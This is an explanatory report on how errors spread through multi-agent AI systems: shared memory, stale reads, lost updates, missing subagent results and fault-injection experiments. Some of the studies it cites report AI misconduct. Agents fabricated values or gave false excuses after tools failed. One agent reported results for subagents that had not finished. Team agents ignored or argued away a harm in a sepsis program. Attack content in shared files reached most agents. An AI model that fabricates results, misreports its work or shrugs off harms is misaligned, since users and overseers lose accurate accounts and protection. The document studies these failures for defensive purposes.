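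## How does an error spread through shared memory and files?

When agents all read the same original, they avoid losing information as it passes from one agent to the next, but they all receive any mistake in the original. The same is true of the notes and files that agents write for one another. An error in shared state can spread further than one in a message because it can reach every agent that later reads the entry, not just the recipients a sender chose.

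### From Hearsay-II to shared folders

Computer scientists call a shared workspace of this kind a blackboard. The design comes from Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. Its modules communicated through the blackboard, a data structure they could all read, instead of sending each other messages. One module posted syllables that might match a stretch of sound. Another responded to new syllables by posting words they might form, and others combined words into phrases. No module's code referred to the other modules, so the researchers could add or remove one without rewriting the rest.

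Everything on that blackboard was a hypothesis. It could hold competing hypotheses about the same sound, each with a credibility rating and links to the hypotheses that supported it. A sentence in a shared text file usually has no such rating or links.

In several current designs, agents share information through a common store. Agents in MetaGPT publish to a common message pool, and each agent selects the kinds of message relevant to its role. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes a shared repository where many different agents store records of their work and search for records left by others. The simplest version is a working directory, where one agent saves a file and another opens it.

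Agents write to and read from shared memory and files at different times. Suppose the research agent saves its wrong heat-pump figure on Monday. An analyst agent opens the file on Tuesday, and in March an agent that sets prices finds it through a search. The research agent sent the figure to neither of them, and the pricing agent may not have existed on that Monday, so a diagram of who sends messages to whom would miss the error's route. The cascade radius depends on how many agents use the entry before someone corrects it, and on how many others use what those agents write.

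Errors in shared memory and files are also harder to correct than errors in messages. An agent that sent a wrong message can write to the same recipients again, but one that wrote a wrong entry can only fix the entry, and can't warn earlier readers unless the system logged who read it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that once an agent's output has entered shared files, editing that agent's own memory no longer corrects everything it influenced.

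### A false entry read as fact

In the simplest case, the store works correctly but contains a wrong entry, like the 40,000 under "2025 sales". If the research agent and the analyst had shared a conversation, the analyst might have seen the search results behind the number. In the spreadsheet, the analyst sees only a number in the correct column.

A false entry can also start in one agent's private memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes research on attacks in which an attacker's false entry moves from there into shared memory, where agents that never encountered the attack can reuse it.

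In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), hostile content in shared files reached 60% to 80% of agents. This result, cited by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, is for one model in three simulated groups of 30 agents. An attacker had designed the content to spread, so the result does not measure how far an ordinary mistake would go.

### A stale read

A stale read happens when an agent acts on a value that was once right but is now out of date. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent updates a customer's shipping address but another keeps retrieving the old one.

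This can happen even if the store always returns the latest version. When an agent reads a file, the text enters its context and stays the same even if the file changes. Suppose a coding agent reads a shared file with a function that returns prices including tax. While it writes an invoicing program around that function, another agent changes the function to return prices without tax. The finished program runs without an error message, but its totals are too low.

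Searching a memory store can have the same effect. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher.

### Two conflicting writes

Suppose two research agents look up heat-pump sales for the two halves of 2025. Each finds 40,000 and adds it to a total in a shared file, which starts at zero:

1. The January–June agent reads the total, 0.
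2. The July–December agent reads the total, also 0.
3. The January–June agent adds 40,000 and saves 40,000.
4. The July–December agent adds 40,000 and saves 40,000.

The file now contains 40,000, although the correct total is 80,000. Both agents found the right figure and added correctly, and both saves succeeded. Database engineers call this a lost update. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a related case in which two agents worked on a computer cluster at the same time. They left it in a state that could not have resulted from running them one after the other, in either order.

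If the store keeps both entries instead of overwriting one, it avoids this loss but may hold contradictory entries. One later agent could retrieve "2025 sales: 40,000" and another "2025 sales: 80,000", and each would use a different figure in its work.

### A summary that replaces its evidence

Shared stores fill up, so agents condense their contents. A note might record that a sales figure of 40,000 covers January to June and that nobody has checked it against the company's report. An agent tidying the store could shorten this to "2025 sales verified at 40,000". Wang and colleagues warn about summaries that turn "not checked" into "verified". If the system then deletes the original note, later readers cannot notice the change.

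Repeated summarizing makes this worse. Many agents keep a running summary of a long task and update it with new events, so each version replaces the last. In the game experiment, Liu graded such notes against the true rules. The notes contained 24% of the facts about a game when GPT-6.1 Sol wrote each one from the previous note and one new life, and 47% when it could also read the full record of earlier lives. The length limit was the same in both cases.

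### What an agent does when its notes are wrong

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, tested how agents react to false notes. Their agent keeps a short panel of notes with its plan and the facts it has verified. When its conversation history becomes too long, it can clear the history and continue with only its instructions, the original question and the panel. The researchers took successful runs on GAIA, a benchmark that often requires research on the web, and altered the notes by hand at different points:

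- **Just after planning,** the agent adopted the altered plan without objection and followed it to the end. It had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict the plan.
- **Several steps after it had verified a fact,** the agent often noticed that the fact had changed, because the original search results were still in its history.
- **After it had cleared its history,** the agent never recovered from a change to a fact that it had recorded earlier.

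Zhu and colleagues ran a small, manual probe and describe the patterns they saw, but they don't report the number of runs or any detection rates. They also altered one agent's own notes, not a store shared by a team. The explanation probably applies to teams too, because an agent that reads another agent's entry has usually never seen the evidence behind it, so it is in much the same position as an agent that has just cleared its history.

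An error of this last kind seems detectable in principle, although Zhu and colleagues call it undetectable. The agent could have looked the fact up again on the web, but it had little reason to, because the panel presented the fact as already verified.

An agent that keeps its whole history can also get stuck on an error. In another example from the same work, an agent without a notes panel misidentified a company on its fifth turn, then spent more than thirty turns looking for a song that did not exist. An agent with the panel answered the question correctly. On 150 difficult research questions, Claude Sonnet 4 got 30.7% right with the panel and the option to clear its history, and 22.7% without them. Notes can therefore improve an agent's work overall while making some errors harder to undo.

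### What developers report

Shared state also fails for more ordinary reasons, such as bugs in the software that stores it. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed issue reports from 21 projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, for *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. A language model picked out the reports that seemed to concern multi-agent problems, and a researcher reviewed its selection by hand, which left 944.

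Memory and state problems made up 14.7% of the reports, or about 139. Only orchestration and execution problems were more common, at 22.0%. In one project, a team's shared context disappeared whenever the next agent took over. In another, the second agent in a sequence often could not see what the first had stored. The same project also failed to combine updates from agents that ran in parallel, so some agents' contributions were missing from the final state. Rehman and colleagues call this state loss, which happens when software overwrites, drops or badly merges updates.

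One reason may be that the frameworks leave this problem to developers. According to *S-Bus* (2026), LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI have no rule about which agent owns a piece of shared state, and detect conflicts only after they occur, if at all.

The 14.7% is a share of reports, so it does not show how often shared memory fails. It also leaves out some relevant cases, because Rehman and colleagues classed problems with agents running in parallel as orchestration problems. It probably misses even more cases of false entries, since developers may not notice a silent failure.

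### Measurements from a live memory service

Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a commercial service that stores memories for groups of agents. They distinguish four ways shared memory can fail and designed one test for each.

| Failure mode | Example | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized leakage | A customer-support agent retrieves notes meant only for finance agents | 72 of 164 searches returned an entry that the agent should not have seen |
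| Stale propagation | One agent keeps using an address that another has updated | Agents in the same group found a new entry in 117 of 120 tests |
| Contradiction persistence | Two incompatible preferences of one user both remain active | The service marked the older entry as outdated in all 90 cases where it had accepted both |
| Provenance collapse | An agent retrieves a fact without its writer, source or date | The test program traced all 50 chains of four linked entries back to the right writers |

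In the test of contradictions, the service often rejected one of the entries before it could compare them, which weakens its apparently perfect result. A filter for near-duplicates blocked 206 of the 400 writes. Contradictory statements can have almost the same wording, as in "2025 sales were 40,000" and "2025 sales were 80,000", so the filter can reject a correction as a repeat and leave the wrong figure in place. Some of the rejections happened only because the test sentences were too similar to one another, so a real team might lose fewer corrections.

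Leaks between groups matter because they let a false entry spread beyond the group where it was stored. The search results show such leaks, although another test, with different entries, found none in 80 searches by agents from outside the group. The researchers also found that an agent could fetch another group's entry directly if it knew the entry's identifier. The company fixed this the next day, and in a repeat test the service refused all 36 such requests.

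Agents could find a new entry in their first search after the service saved it, but saving typically took 1.8 seconds. When many agents wrote at once, about one write in a hundred took 19 seconds or longer.

Most of these researchers work for the company that makes MemClaw, though they report its faults openly. They tested it under a single customer account and did not compare it with another product. A scripted test program wrote and read all the entries, so the results show how the store behaves but not what a language model would do with an outdated or contradictory entry.

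### What the remedies cost

If only one agent may write to each file, two agents can't overwrite each other's work. The two research agents would each save their half-year figure to their own file, and a program would add the figures. But as *CoAgent* points out, this requires knowing in advance what each agent will write, which is often impossible when agents plan as they go. Running one agent at a time avoids this problem but is slower than running them in parallel. Developers can also give each agent its own copy of the files and merge the copies at the end. That still fails if one agent relied on something that another was changing in its own copy.

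Version numbers let several agents work on the same files. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that records the version of every file an agent reads. When the agent tries to save a file, the system checks whether any of the files it read has changed. If one has, the system rejects the write, returns the current contents and lets the agent try again. In the sales example, the July–December agent's save would fail because the total had changed since it read the file. It would then read 40,000, add its own 40,000 and save the correct total. The same check would have stopped the invoicing program that relied on an old version of the price function.

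Each rejection uses time and tokens, because a model has to redo some of its work. Many rejections are also unnecessary. An agent may have scanned dozens of files, and a new line in a log rarely affects its plan. *CoAgent* therefore lets the model judge whether a change matters and repeat only the actions that depended on the old value. This saves work, but the protection then depends on how well the model judges.

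An append-only log, in which agents can add lines but never change or delete them, prevents lost updates and preserves the history. However, the log keeps growing, and readers have to work out which line is current. Marking old entries as superseded helps, as long as the system recognizes that two entries are about the same thing. The system also needs a rule for choosing between them. If the rule is to always use the newest entry, a later mistake will replace a correct figure.

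None of these measures would have caught the original 40,000, which one agent wrote once and nobody overwrote. The most relevant remedy for false entries is to record each fact's provenance, meaning where it came from. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing a pointer to the evidence with every verified fact, so that an agent can reopen the source after clearing its history. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the logs of 95 failed runs and judge which safeguards could have addressed the error. It chose provenance in 36 runs (38%) and considered it the most direct safeguard in 20 of them. In most of these, an agent had made something up, and a rule against storing claims without a source would have blocked it. But nobody reran the tasks with such a rule, so the 38% is an informed guess. An agent can also cite a real source and misread it, as the research agent might have done with the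 half-year figure.

A pointer is useful only if the source still exists, so the system also has to keep the original evidence. Storing it takes little compute compared with having a model read it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on GAIA, a small model that kept its whole history in context processed about 1.1 million tokens per question. After it was trained to keep notes and clear its history, the same model processed about 136,000 and answered more questions correctly. A reasonable compromise is to let agents work from short notes but require them to open the stored original before they act on an important fact.

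Even a good correction does not undo what agents have already done with the wrong entry. Restoring an earlier checkpoint of the store also falls short, because it removes the 40,000 from the spreadsheet but not from a report that a writer agent has already published. Wang and colleagues propose storing each fact with a list of the conclusions that depend on it, so that changing the fact marks those conclusions as invalid. For this to work, agents would have to record what they relied on each time they wrote something, including facts that seemed too obvious to mention.

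## What happens when a subagent's result is missing, partial or failed?

A missing result leaves nothing to check, unlike a wrong entry in a shared file, which anyone can read. If the heat-pump sales figure for the second half of 2025 never arrives, the analyst may mistake half a year's sales for the whole year's. Whether that happens depends largely on what the orchestrator receives instead of the figure.

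### What the orchestrator receives

A subagent can stop early because it crashes, because its model provider turns away further requests, or because it reaches a limit on turns or spending. The orchestrator learns only what the surrounding software reports. Claude Code, for example, is a coding tool whose main agent can start subagents. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* and the Anthropic guide for developers who build on the same software, the main agent receives the following when it waits for a subagent:

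| What happens to the subagent | What the main agent receives |
|---|---|
| A server error or rate limit cuts it off after it has written some text | The partial text, with a note that the subagent did not finish |
| The same error cuts it off before it has written any text | An error message that the agent terminated early |
| It reaches its turn limit | Its output, marked as partial |
| It cannot start because too many subagents are running | A refusal that names the limit |

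These signals are fairly new. In older versions, the main agent could receive the text of a server error as if it were the subagent's findings. A subagent whose tool names were all misspelled started with no tools and could return an empty or confusing answer. Claude also sometimes reported results for a background subagent that had not finished. Anthropic has fixed all three problems, but other software has similar ones. In one bug report that Rehman and colleagues quote, a chain of agents stopped after the first one.

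Agents from different companies need a common way to report such outcomes. A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol that Google published in 2025, provides one. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that an A2A task is always in one of nine states, four of which are final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines "completed" as finished successfully and "failed" as finished with an error.

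No task state means "partly done", so a research agent that found sales figures for ten of twelve months has to choose between "completed" and "failed". It can attach the ten months of figures and explain the gap in a status message. But an orchestrator that looks only at the state will overlook the gap if the agent chose "completed", and may throw away ten months of good data if it chose "failed". A finished task accepts no more messages, so the orchestrator has to open a new task to request the other two months.

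A task's state can also lose detail on the way to the orchestrator. In the version of A2A that the healthcare AI company Corti offers, one of the two connection types reports a rejected task as "failed" and gives the reason only in the status message. An orchestrator that ignores the message might keep sending work to an agent that has refused it.

Work can be missing even when a subagent's result appears successful. *QwenGyre* (2026), which describes software for training agents, includes a run in which a main agent tried to start four subagents when the system allowed only two at a time. It started the remaining work later, but one subagent's first attempt was interrupted. A test run then reported "OK" for 259 tests, but a separate check could not find several of the project's packages, so the main agent had to launch another attempt.

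### When "nothing found" means "the search failed"

An empty result is hard to interpret because it may be a correct answer. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. With the job level written as "vp" and the range as "51,200", the service returned 28,417 people. With "vice_president" instead of "vp", it returned none. With "vp" and the range written as "51-200", it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no size limit, because it had ignored the range. All the replies carried the same success code.

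A subagent that received the zero could easily report that no such people exist. When the researchers gave twelve models ordinary tasks with services of this kind, the models noticed the failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases they told the user that nothing matched, and in another 12% they invented a figure. The researchers chose searches whose accepted terms were not fully published, so these rates don't apply to searches in general. Several of the researchers work for Monid, whose service they used to reach the databases.

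Agents do much better when the tool says that it failed. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash request values from tools that never returned a usable one. When the tool reported an error, the model always told the truth about it. When the tool reported "ok" anyway, the share of dishonest answers depended on what came back:

- **45.3%** when the word "REDACTED" stood in place of the value
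- **23.3%** when the value was garbled
- **8.1%** when the result was empty, for example with the message "no rows returned"
- **3.5%** when the reply broke off before the value

"Dishonest" here covers made-up or garbled values presented as real, as well as false excuses, such as a claim that the model isn't allowed to see the data. In this experiment, the model did better when data was visibly missing than when something else appeared in its place.

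Sethi and colleagues also checked the standard instructions in nine agent frameworks and found that none covered what the model should do when a tool fails. Adding one sentence that required the model to state "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. The same sentence might help subagents report to an orchestrator, though the experiment tested only single agents and used a model from 2025.

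Such a flag works only if some component can detect that the result is unusable. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool cannot detect its own failure. An orchestrator can partly make up for this by having each subagent list the searches it ran and the period or sources they covered. "No results for July to December in the manufacturer's annual report" is much easier to judge than "no results".

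Incomplete results may also be more common than empty ones. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audits 15 tools from ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents, and records 28 completeness problems, more than any other kind. The audit illustrates what can go wrong but was not designed to measure how often it does.

### An experiment with damaged messages

The most detailed evidence on missing and partial results comes from *When Messages Go Wrong*, for which Zhou and colleagues ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times. They used 100 tasks: shopping, site administration and forum questions on simulated websites, bug fixes in real software, and office work in a simulated company. Each task ran three times with each combination of three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and two smaller Qwen models) and three workflows:

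- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to a decision agent.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor delegates the task to a worker, then checks the worker's evidence and makes the decision itself.
- **Flat:** the same chain as Sequential, plus a direct link that carries a copy of the worker's evidence to the decision agent.

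The researchers interfered with messages at three stages: requests to an agent or tool, observations returned by a tool or website, and evidence handoffs, which carry the worker's findings to the agent that checks them or makes the decision. Depending on the run, they dropped the message, delayed it past its deadline, removed part of it, altered it or replaced it with an old one. They did not change the models, and they also ran every task without a fault for comparison.

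Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in task failure. This figure does not estimate how often real systems fail, because every one of these runs contained a deliberate fault and some of the tasks would have failed anyway. It also depends on which faults were chosen. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment affected the evidence handoff, the last point at which most of these teams could lose the information.

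For 8,335 of the failures, about two-thirds, the researchers had complete records of whether any component noticed the fault. Of these, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent. The share differed enormously between faults:

| Fault | Failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence is missing | 76.2% |
| The content is altered | 26.3% |
| An old message replaces the current one | 10.0% |
| A request never arrives | 2.3% |
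| Evidence never arrives or misses its deadline | 0% |

A partial result can be more dangerous for an orchestrator than a missing one, because it lets the next agent start work with incomplete evidence. When no evidence arrives, the agent that needs it keeps waiting, and the software can detect that.

### Three missing fields

In one run on the Reddit-style forum, the worker sent its answer to the verifier with supporting evidence, but the fault removed three required fields from that evidence. The message was still well-formed, so the software delivered it. The verifier should have rejected it but accepted it. No component reported a problem or tried to recover the fields, and the run failed.

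This run's final answer was correct. The run still failed because, for tasks that depend on evidence, the researchers could require the expected evidence as well as the right answer. That standard is sensible if someone needs to check the answer later, but it means the 76.2% doesn't measure how often a user would have received a wrong answer.

The damage also depended on the task. In the Flat workflow, partial evidence led to failure in every software and office run but in only 53.0% of shopping runs. Altered evidence caused failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but in only 3.1% of software runs. The researchers attribute these differences to how each workflow uses its evidence. The software and office workflows need explicit evidence for the final decision, so a missing field makes the run fail. In a shopping task, the agent may already have taken the right action on the website before the fault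 changes the evidence that the action succeeded.

### Why one workflow did so much better

Flat succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical. This is weak evidence that teams without a hierarchy are more robust, because the researchers had built an advantage into Flat. Its direct link carried a copy of the evidence from before the point where they injected the fault, so the decision agent still had an undamaged copy if the verifier's disappeared.

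When the evidence never arrived, Flat's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than Sequential's. When a request or an observation went missing earlier in the process, the two rates differed by at most 0.7 points, because the loss had already damaged the worker's evidence before Flat copied it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for keeping a spare copy than for using a flat team. Studies that vary the number and arrangement of agents are a better test of topology.

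Agents could also recover lost information by looking it up again. In the site-administration tasks, the worker loads tables from a website in a loop. The researchers examined 110 Sequential and Hierarchical runs with DeepSeek in which an observation went missing. In 82, another table arrived later, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs with no later table all failed. When the evidence handoff went missing in the same tasks, browsing was already over. No agent looked anything up again, and every run failed.

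The spare copy barely reduced silent failures. Among runs with complete records, 17.6% of Sequential runs and 16.6% of Flat runs failed silently. Flat had far fewer failures of other kinds, so silent ones made up about half of its failures, compared with less than a fifth in Sequential. Partial and altered evidence caused nearly all of the silent failures, even though the decision agent had an undamaged copy. A second copy seems to be of limited use unless an agent compares it with the first.

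Switching between the three models helped even less, rescuing at most 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to Flat rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. None of the three was a leading model, though, so a stronger one might detect more missing evidence.

### Resending messages and checking evidence

In another 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection. Execution-side protection resends lost messages and discards duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether the evidence contains what the task needs and, if not, fetches it again from the source.

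The two methods fixed separate sets of failures. Of 106 runs that failed without protection, resending rescued 72 and checking the evidence rescued the other 34. Resending raised the success rate from 0% to 100% when a message went missing or arrived twice, but did little for incomplete evidence, because another copy of a partial message has the same gap. Checking the evidence raised the success rate for partial messages from 55.6% to 100%. In a separate test on the forum tasks, it raised the rate from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same as without any fault.

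Fetching evidence again works only if the new copy arrives intact. In the Sequential workflow, the two protections together recovered all 18 test runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none when it also affected later deliveries. The Flat workflow withstood the repeated fault because of its direct link, but it failed in every run when the fault affected that link too.

The check's perfect score is probably a best case, because the researchers chose the faults and the check had a definition of the expected evidence. In open-ended research, an orchestrator may not detect that a report with four findings is missing a fifth.

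The check was also useful when the final answer was right. In one set of Flat runs with faults and no protection, every run succeeded, but an agent had accepted faulty evidence in 97.2% of them. Evidence protection removed these errors. In fault-free runs, fetching evidence again only when the check failed used about 13% to 15% fewer web requests than fetching it again every time.

### Stop, retry, reassign or continue?

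An orchestrator that detects a missing or incomplete result still has to choose what to do. None of these studies directly compared its four main options, so the argument for each depends partly on indirect evidence and partly on how much harm a mistake would do.

A retry makes sense after a temporary failure, such as a timeout or an overloaded server, but the orchestrator should first check whether the subagent had already acted. If the subagent placed an order and only the confirmation went missing, running the task again could buy the goods twice. Looking up the order is safer. Evidence protection in the experiment similarly fetched missing evidence without repeating the completed action. Claude Code can also resume most kinds of subagent with their full history, which saves work, but the subagent may repeat any error in that history.

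Retrying is wasteful if the subagent is likely to fail again for the same reason. If it lacks a necessary tool, the orchestrator should reassign the work to an agent that has it. If the subtask was badly chosen, the orchestrator should divide the task differently. In *HTN-Orchestrate*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that could replan once and keep the evidence from its first attempt. It answered 92.0% of 200 difficult web-research questions correctly, compared with 89.5% when it could not replan. This gain of only five questions required about 22% more calls to subagents.

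Continuing is reasonable if the partial result is useful and later agents can see what is missing. Deng and colleagues' system labels each result "resolved" or "open". Later subtasks can use an open result, and if the budget runs out, the final answer lists what the system could not establish. The researchers did not test how much these labels contributed to the system's accuracy, but labels like these could prevent an error in the heat-pump example. The orchestrator would pass on "January to June: 40,000; July to December: no result, agent timed out". Any code that added the two halves would return "unknown" instead of counting the missing half as zero. The writer could still report that the manufacturer sold 40,000 heat pumps in the first half of 2025, and that the year's sales rose if it sold more than 20,000 in the second half.

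The orchestrator should stop when the next step depends on the missing information and is hard to undo. If a purchasing agent is about to order parts for next year based on the sales trend, the orchestrator should hold the order until it has the second-half figure or a person decides to go ahead without it. By contrast, a paragraph that states what is missing does little harm, and someone can complete it later.

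## Which errors do downstream agents catch, and which do they build on?

An orchestrator can retry, reassign or stop a task only if some component detects a problem. When a result is complete and well-formed, the agent that uses it usually has to detect any error. Several groups have planted errors in chains and teams of agents to see which ones later agents repair and which they pass on.

### Five faults in an arithmetic chain

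In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a series of calculations in which each stage uses the previous stage's result. They wrote one of five faults into the prompt, ran each fault 30 times, and compared the final answer with the correct one. They then presented the same calculations as a loan application that passes through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager.

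| Fault | Correct final answers, arithmetic | Correct final answers, loan application | Average number of later stages corrupted, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool call fails | 100% | 70% | 0 |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 1.4 |
| The context is polluted | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Subagents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% | 2 |

When the tool failed in the arithmetic version, the model did the calculation itself. When the instruction was ambiguous, it sometimes inferred the right operation. When the context was polluted, it continued from a corrupted value and never recovered.

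Two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, also repaired every tool fault but never recovered from polluted context. Opus is the strongest of the three, but it resolved only 10% of the ambiguous instructions, while Sonnet resolved 33% in the same comparison. With 30 runs per fault, that difference could be due to chance.

Automatic retries did not help with polluted context, conflicting outputs or premature actions. The fault stayed in the prompt, so the model repeated the error, and the retries only delayed its detection.

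Chen and colleagues also varied the length of the chain from three stages to seven. The average cascade radius for the four faults other than tool failures grew from 0.93 to 4.67. They concede that this growth is partly a result of the chain's design, because every stage has to use the value from the previous one. Three of the four faults corrupted every later stage at every length, so their radius had to rise as the chain grew.

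The ambiguous instruction is more informative because the model sometimes recovered from it. On average, it corrupted 70% of later stages in the shortest chain (0.7 of one) and 74% in the longest (3.7 of five). If each later stage had its own chance of catching the error, this share should have fallen as the chain got longer. It stayed roughly level, which suggests that the model either resolved the ambiguity where it arose or not at all.

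A single Claude agent played every stage in these experiments, so the results show how a model treats a bad value in its prompt. They are only indirect evidence of how separate agents treat one another's work.

A follow-up test suggests that the model didn't object partly because it had nothing to compare the number with. Chen and colleagues allowed it to correct anything suspicious at the faulty stage. When they also gave it the correct value from the stage before, it recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool failures. Without that value it recovered from 8%, no better than with the ordinary policies. The comparison has only 24 pairs of runs, but the difference is large.

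### Fifteen faults in three working systems

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted errors in three existing multi-agent systems. MetaGPT writes code through a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends faulty answers back for revision. Camel pairs an agent that gives instructions with one that carries them out, here on a simulated shopping website. Each system ran with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3.

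The fifteen faults include badly formed tool calls, lost memory, invented facts, contradictory instructions and duplicate messages. For each one, the researchers took the tasks that a system had solved without a fault and measured what share it still solved with the fault. They ran each task once per condition, so a system may have failed some tasks by chance. This matters most for Camel, which solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks without a fault.

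Jia and colleagues sort the systems' defences into four tiers by what repairs the error. Mechanism-level defences are built into the workflow, such as automatic retries or Table-Critic's revision loop. Rule-based defences are ordinary code, such as a filter that deletes duplicate messages. Prompt-level defences are instructions that keep an agent to its role. Reasoning-level defences depend on the model detecting a contradiction or inferring what is missing.

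Mechanisms and rules worked well on faults with a recognizable form. They triggered in at least 85% of the runs with a faulty tool call, and fixed the call every time they triggered. MetaGPT's filters removed duplicated and looping messages, and the system still solved over 93% of its tasks. However, tasks could still fail after the immediate error was fixed. With some faulty tool calls, the success rate after a repair was only a little over 61%.

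False content was much harder to handle. For the "hallucination" fault, another model rewrote a message to include a plausible falsehood, or to state as certain something that had been "likely". This is close to what happened to the heat-pump figure. With this fault, MetaGPT solved 45% of its tasks using GPT-5 and 23% using DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5 checking what it received against the original task specification.

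MetaGPT's shared message pool also let later agents recover information that had been lost from a plan. Under that fault, MetaGPT kept over 90% of its tasks, compared with about 67% for Camel, which has no shared pool. As in the arithmetic chain, agents did better when they still had access to a correct version.

### A judge told to trust its colleague

*MAS-FIRE* tested a fault called "blind trust" in Table-Critic by instructing the judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally and planting errors in that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, the system still solved 6.3% of the tasks it had solved without the fault, compared with 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3. Based on their fault-free scores, that is about 22 of 348 tasks for GPT-5 and 221 of 313 for DeepSeek-V3.

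GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction and accepted the errors. DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and challenged the suspicious answers, which set off the revision loop. Jia and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can make a system less robust when the system's recovery depends on an agent disobeying a corrupted instruction.

That conclusion applies more narrowly than the figures suggest. Disobedience improves the score in this test because the planted instruction is bad, but a judge that ignored good instructions would cause other failures. The gap also appeared only in Table-Critic. MetaGPT and Camel scored 0% under blind trust, so a less obedient model did not help in a system without a working revision loop. Both of the language models compared are well behind today's best.

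If a checking agent follows instructions closely, an ordinary instruction such as "use the figures from the research agent" could have a similar effect to telling it to trust everything it receives, which few developers would do.

### Why agents that could check often don't

Agents also skip checks even when no one has told them to trust each other. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams behaved less ethically than single agents across twelve tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, then investigated why.

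In one of their tasks, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to decide which goal to favour. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one module. Every agent in the team could run commands in the shared workspace, so any of them could have tested the finished program.

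With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. Teams ran the complete program on real data less often than the single agent did, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing sepsis cases. When they did notice, they were also less likely to try to fix the problem. Some agents left it to another agent, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and others ignored it.

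Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for when each bystander leaves it to someone else to help. To estimate how much it mattered, they pooled the results of five models and found that the single agent led by 24 points. When they adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the lead shrank to 4 points, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the original lead.

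The same behaviours accounted for only 16% of a 12-point gap on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Even the 84% is a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign which teams would test their work. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from the logs. It had access to each run's outcome, but it had to support every label with a quotation.

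This is indirect evidence about error cascades. The researchers planted no errors, tested only Claude models, and measured how teams balanced two incompatible goals. But agents that see a colleague's module as someone else's job may well see checking a colleague's figure that way too. In the heat-pump example, an analyst who could open the original sales table might still assume that the research agent had checked the dates.

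In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification for the team and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to edit any file. On the sepsis task, only this combination reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level. On the recommender task, it brought teams within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6.

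Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably work, and neither did a group chat or having agents review one another's modules. The written specification seems to have helped in a different way from the safety lead. It probably made the coders more cautious in their own modules, but it did not lead teams to test more.

### When an agent objects and nothing changes

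Even an agent that finds an error may be unable to stop it. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organizations and kept their own files private. They found no case of an agent reopening a source or repeating a query to check another agent's factual claim.

One team had to look up the result of the 2026 World Cup final, and only one of the agents it could ask had web access. That agent's built-in browsing tool was blocked, so it reported that it could not search, although it could have fetched the page with a shell command. The team failed the task. Another agent in the same position used a shell command and found the result.

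In a simulated security incident, the lead agent had isolated vpn-gw-1, but an analyst agent had a record that listed vpn-gw-2 as the compromised machine. The analyst pointed out the conflict, cited its record and asked the lead to isolate vpn-gw-2. The lead replied, "I cannot authorize changing the lead desk's containment target," and told the analyst to note the disagreement in a separate record.

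The analyst did so and named vpn-gw-2 in its written account, but it entered vpn-gw-1 in the field for the contained machine. A program that read only that field would find two records that appeared to agree and no sign of the objection.

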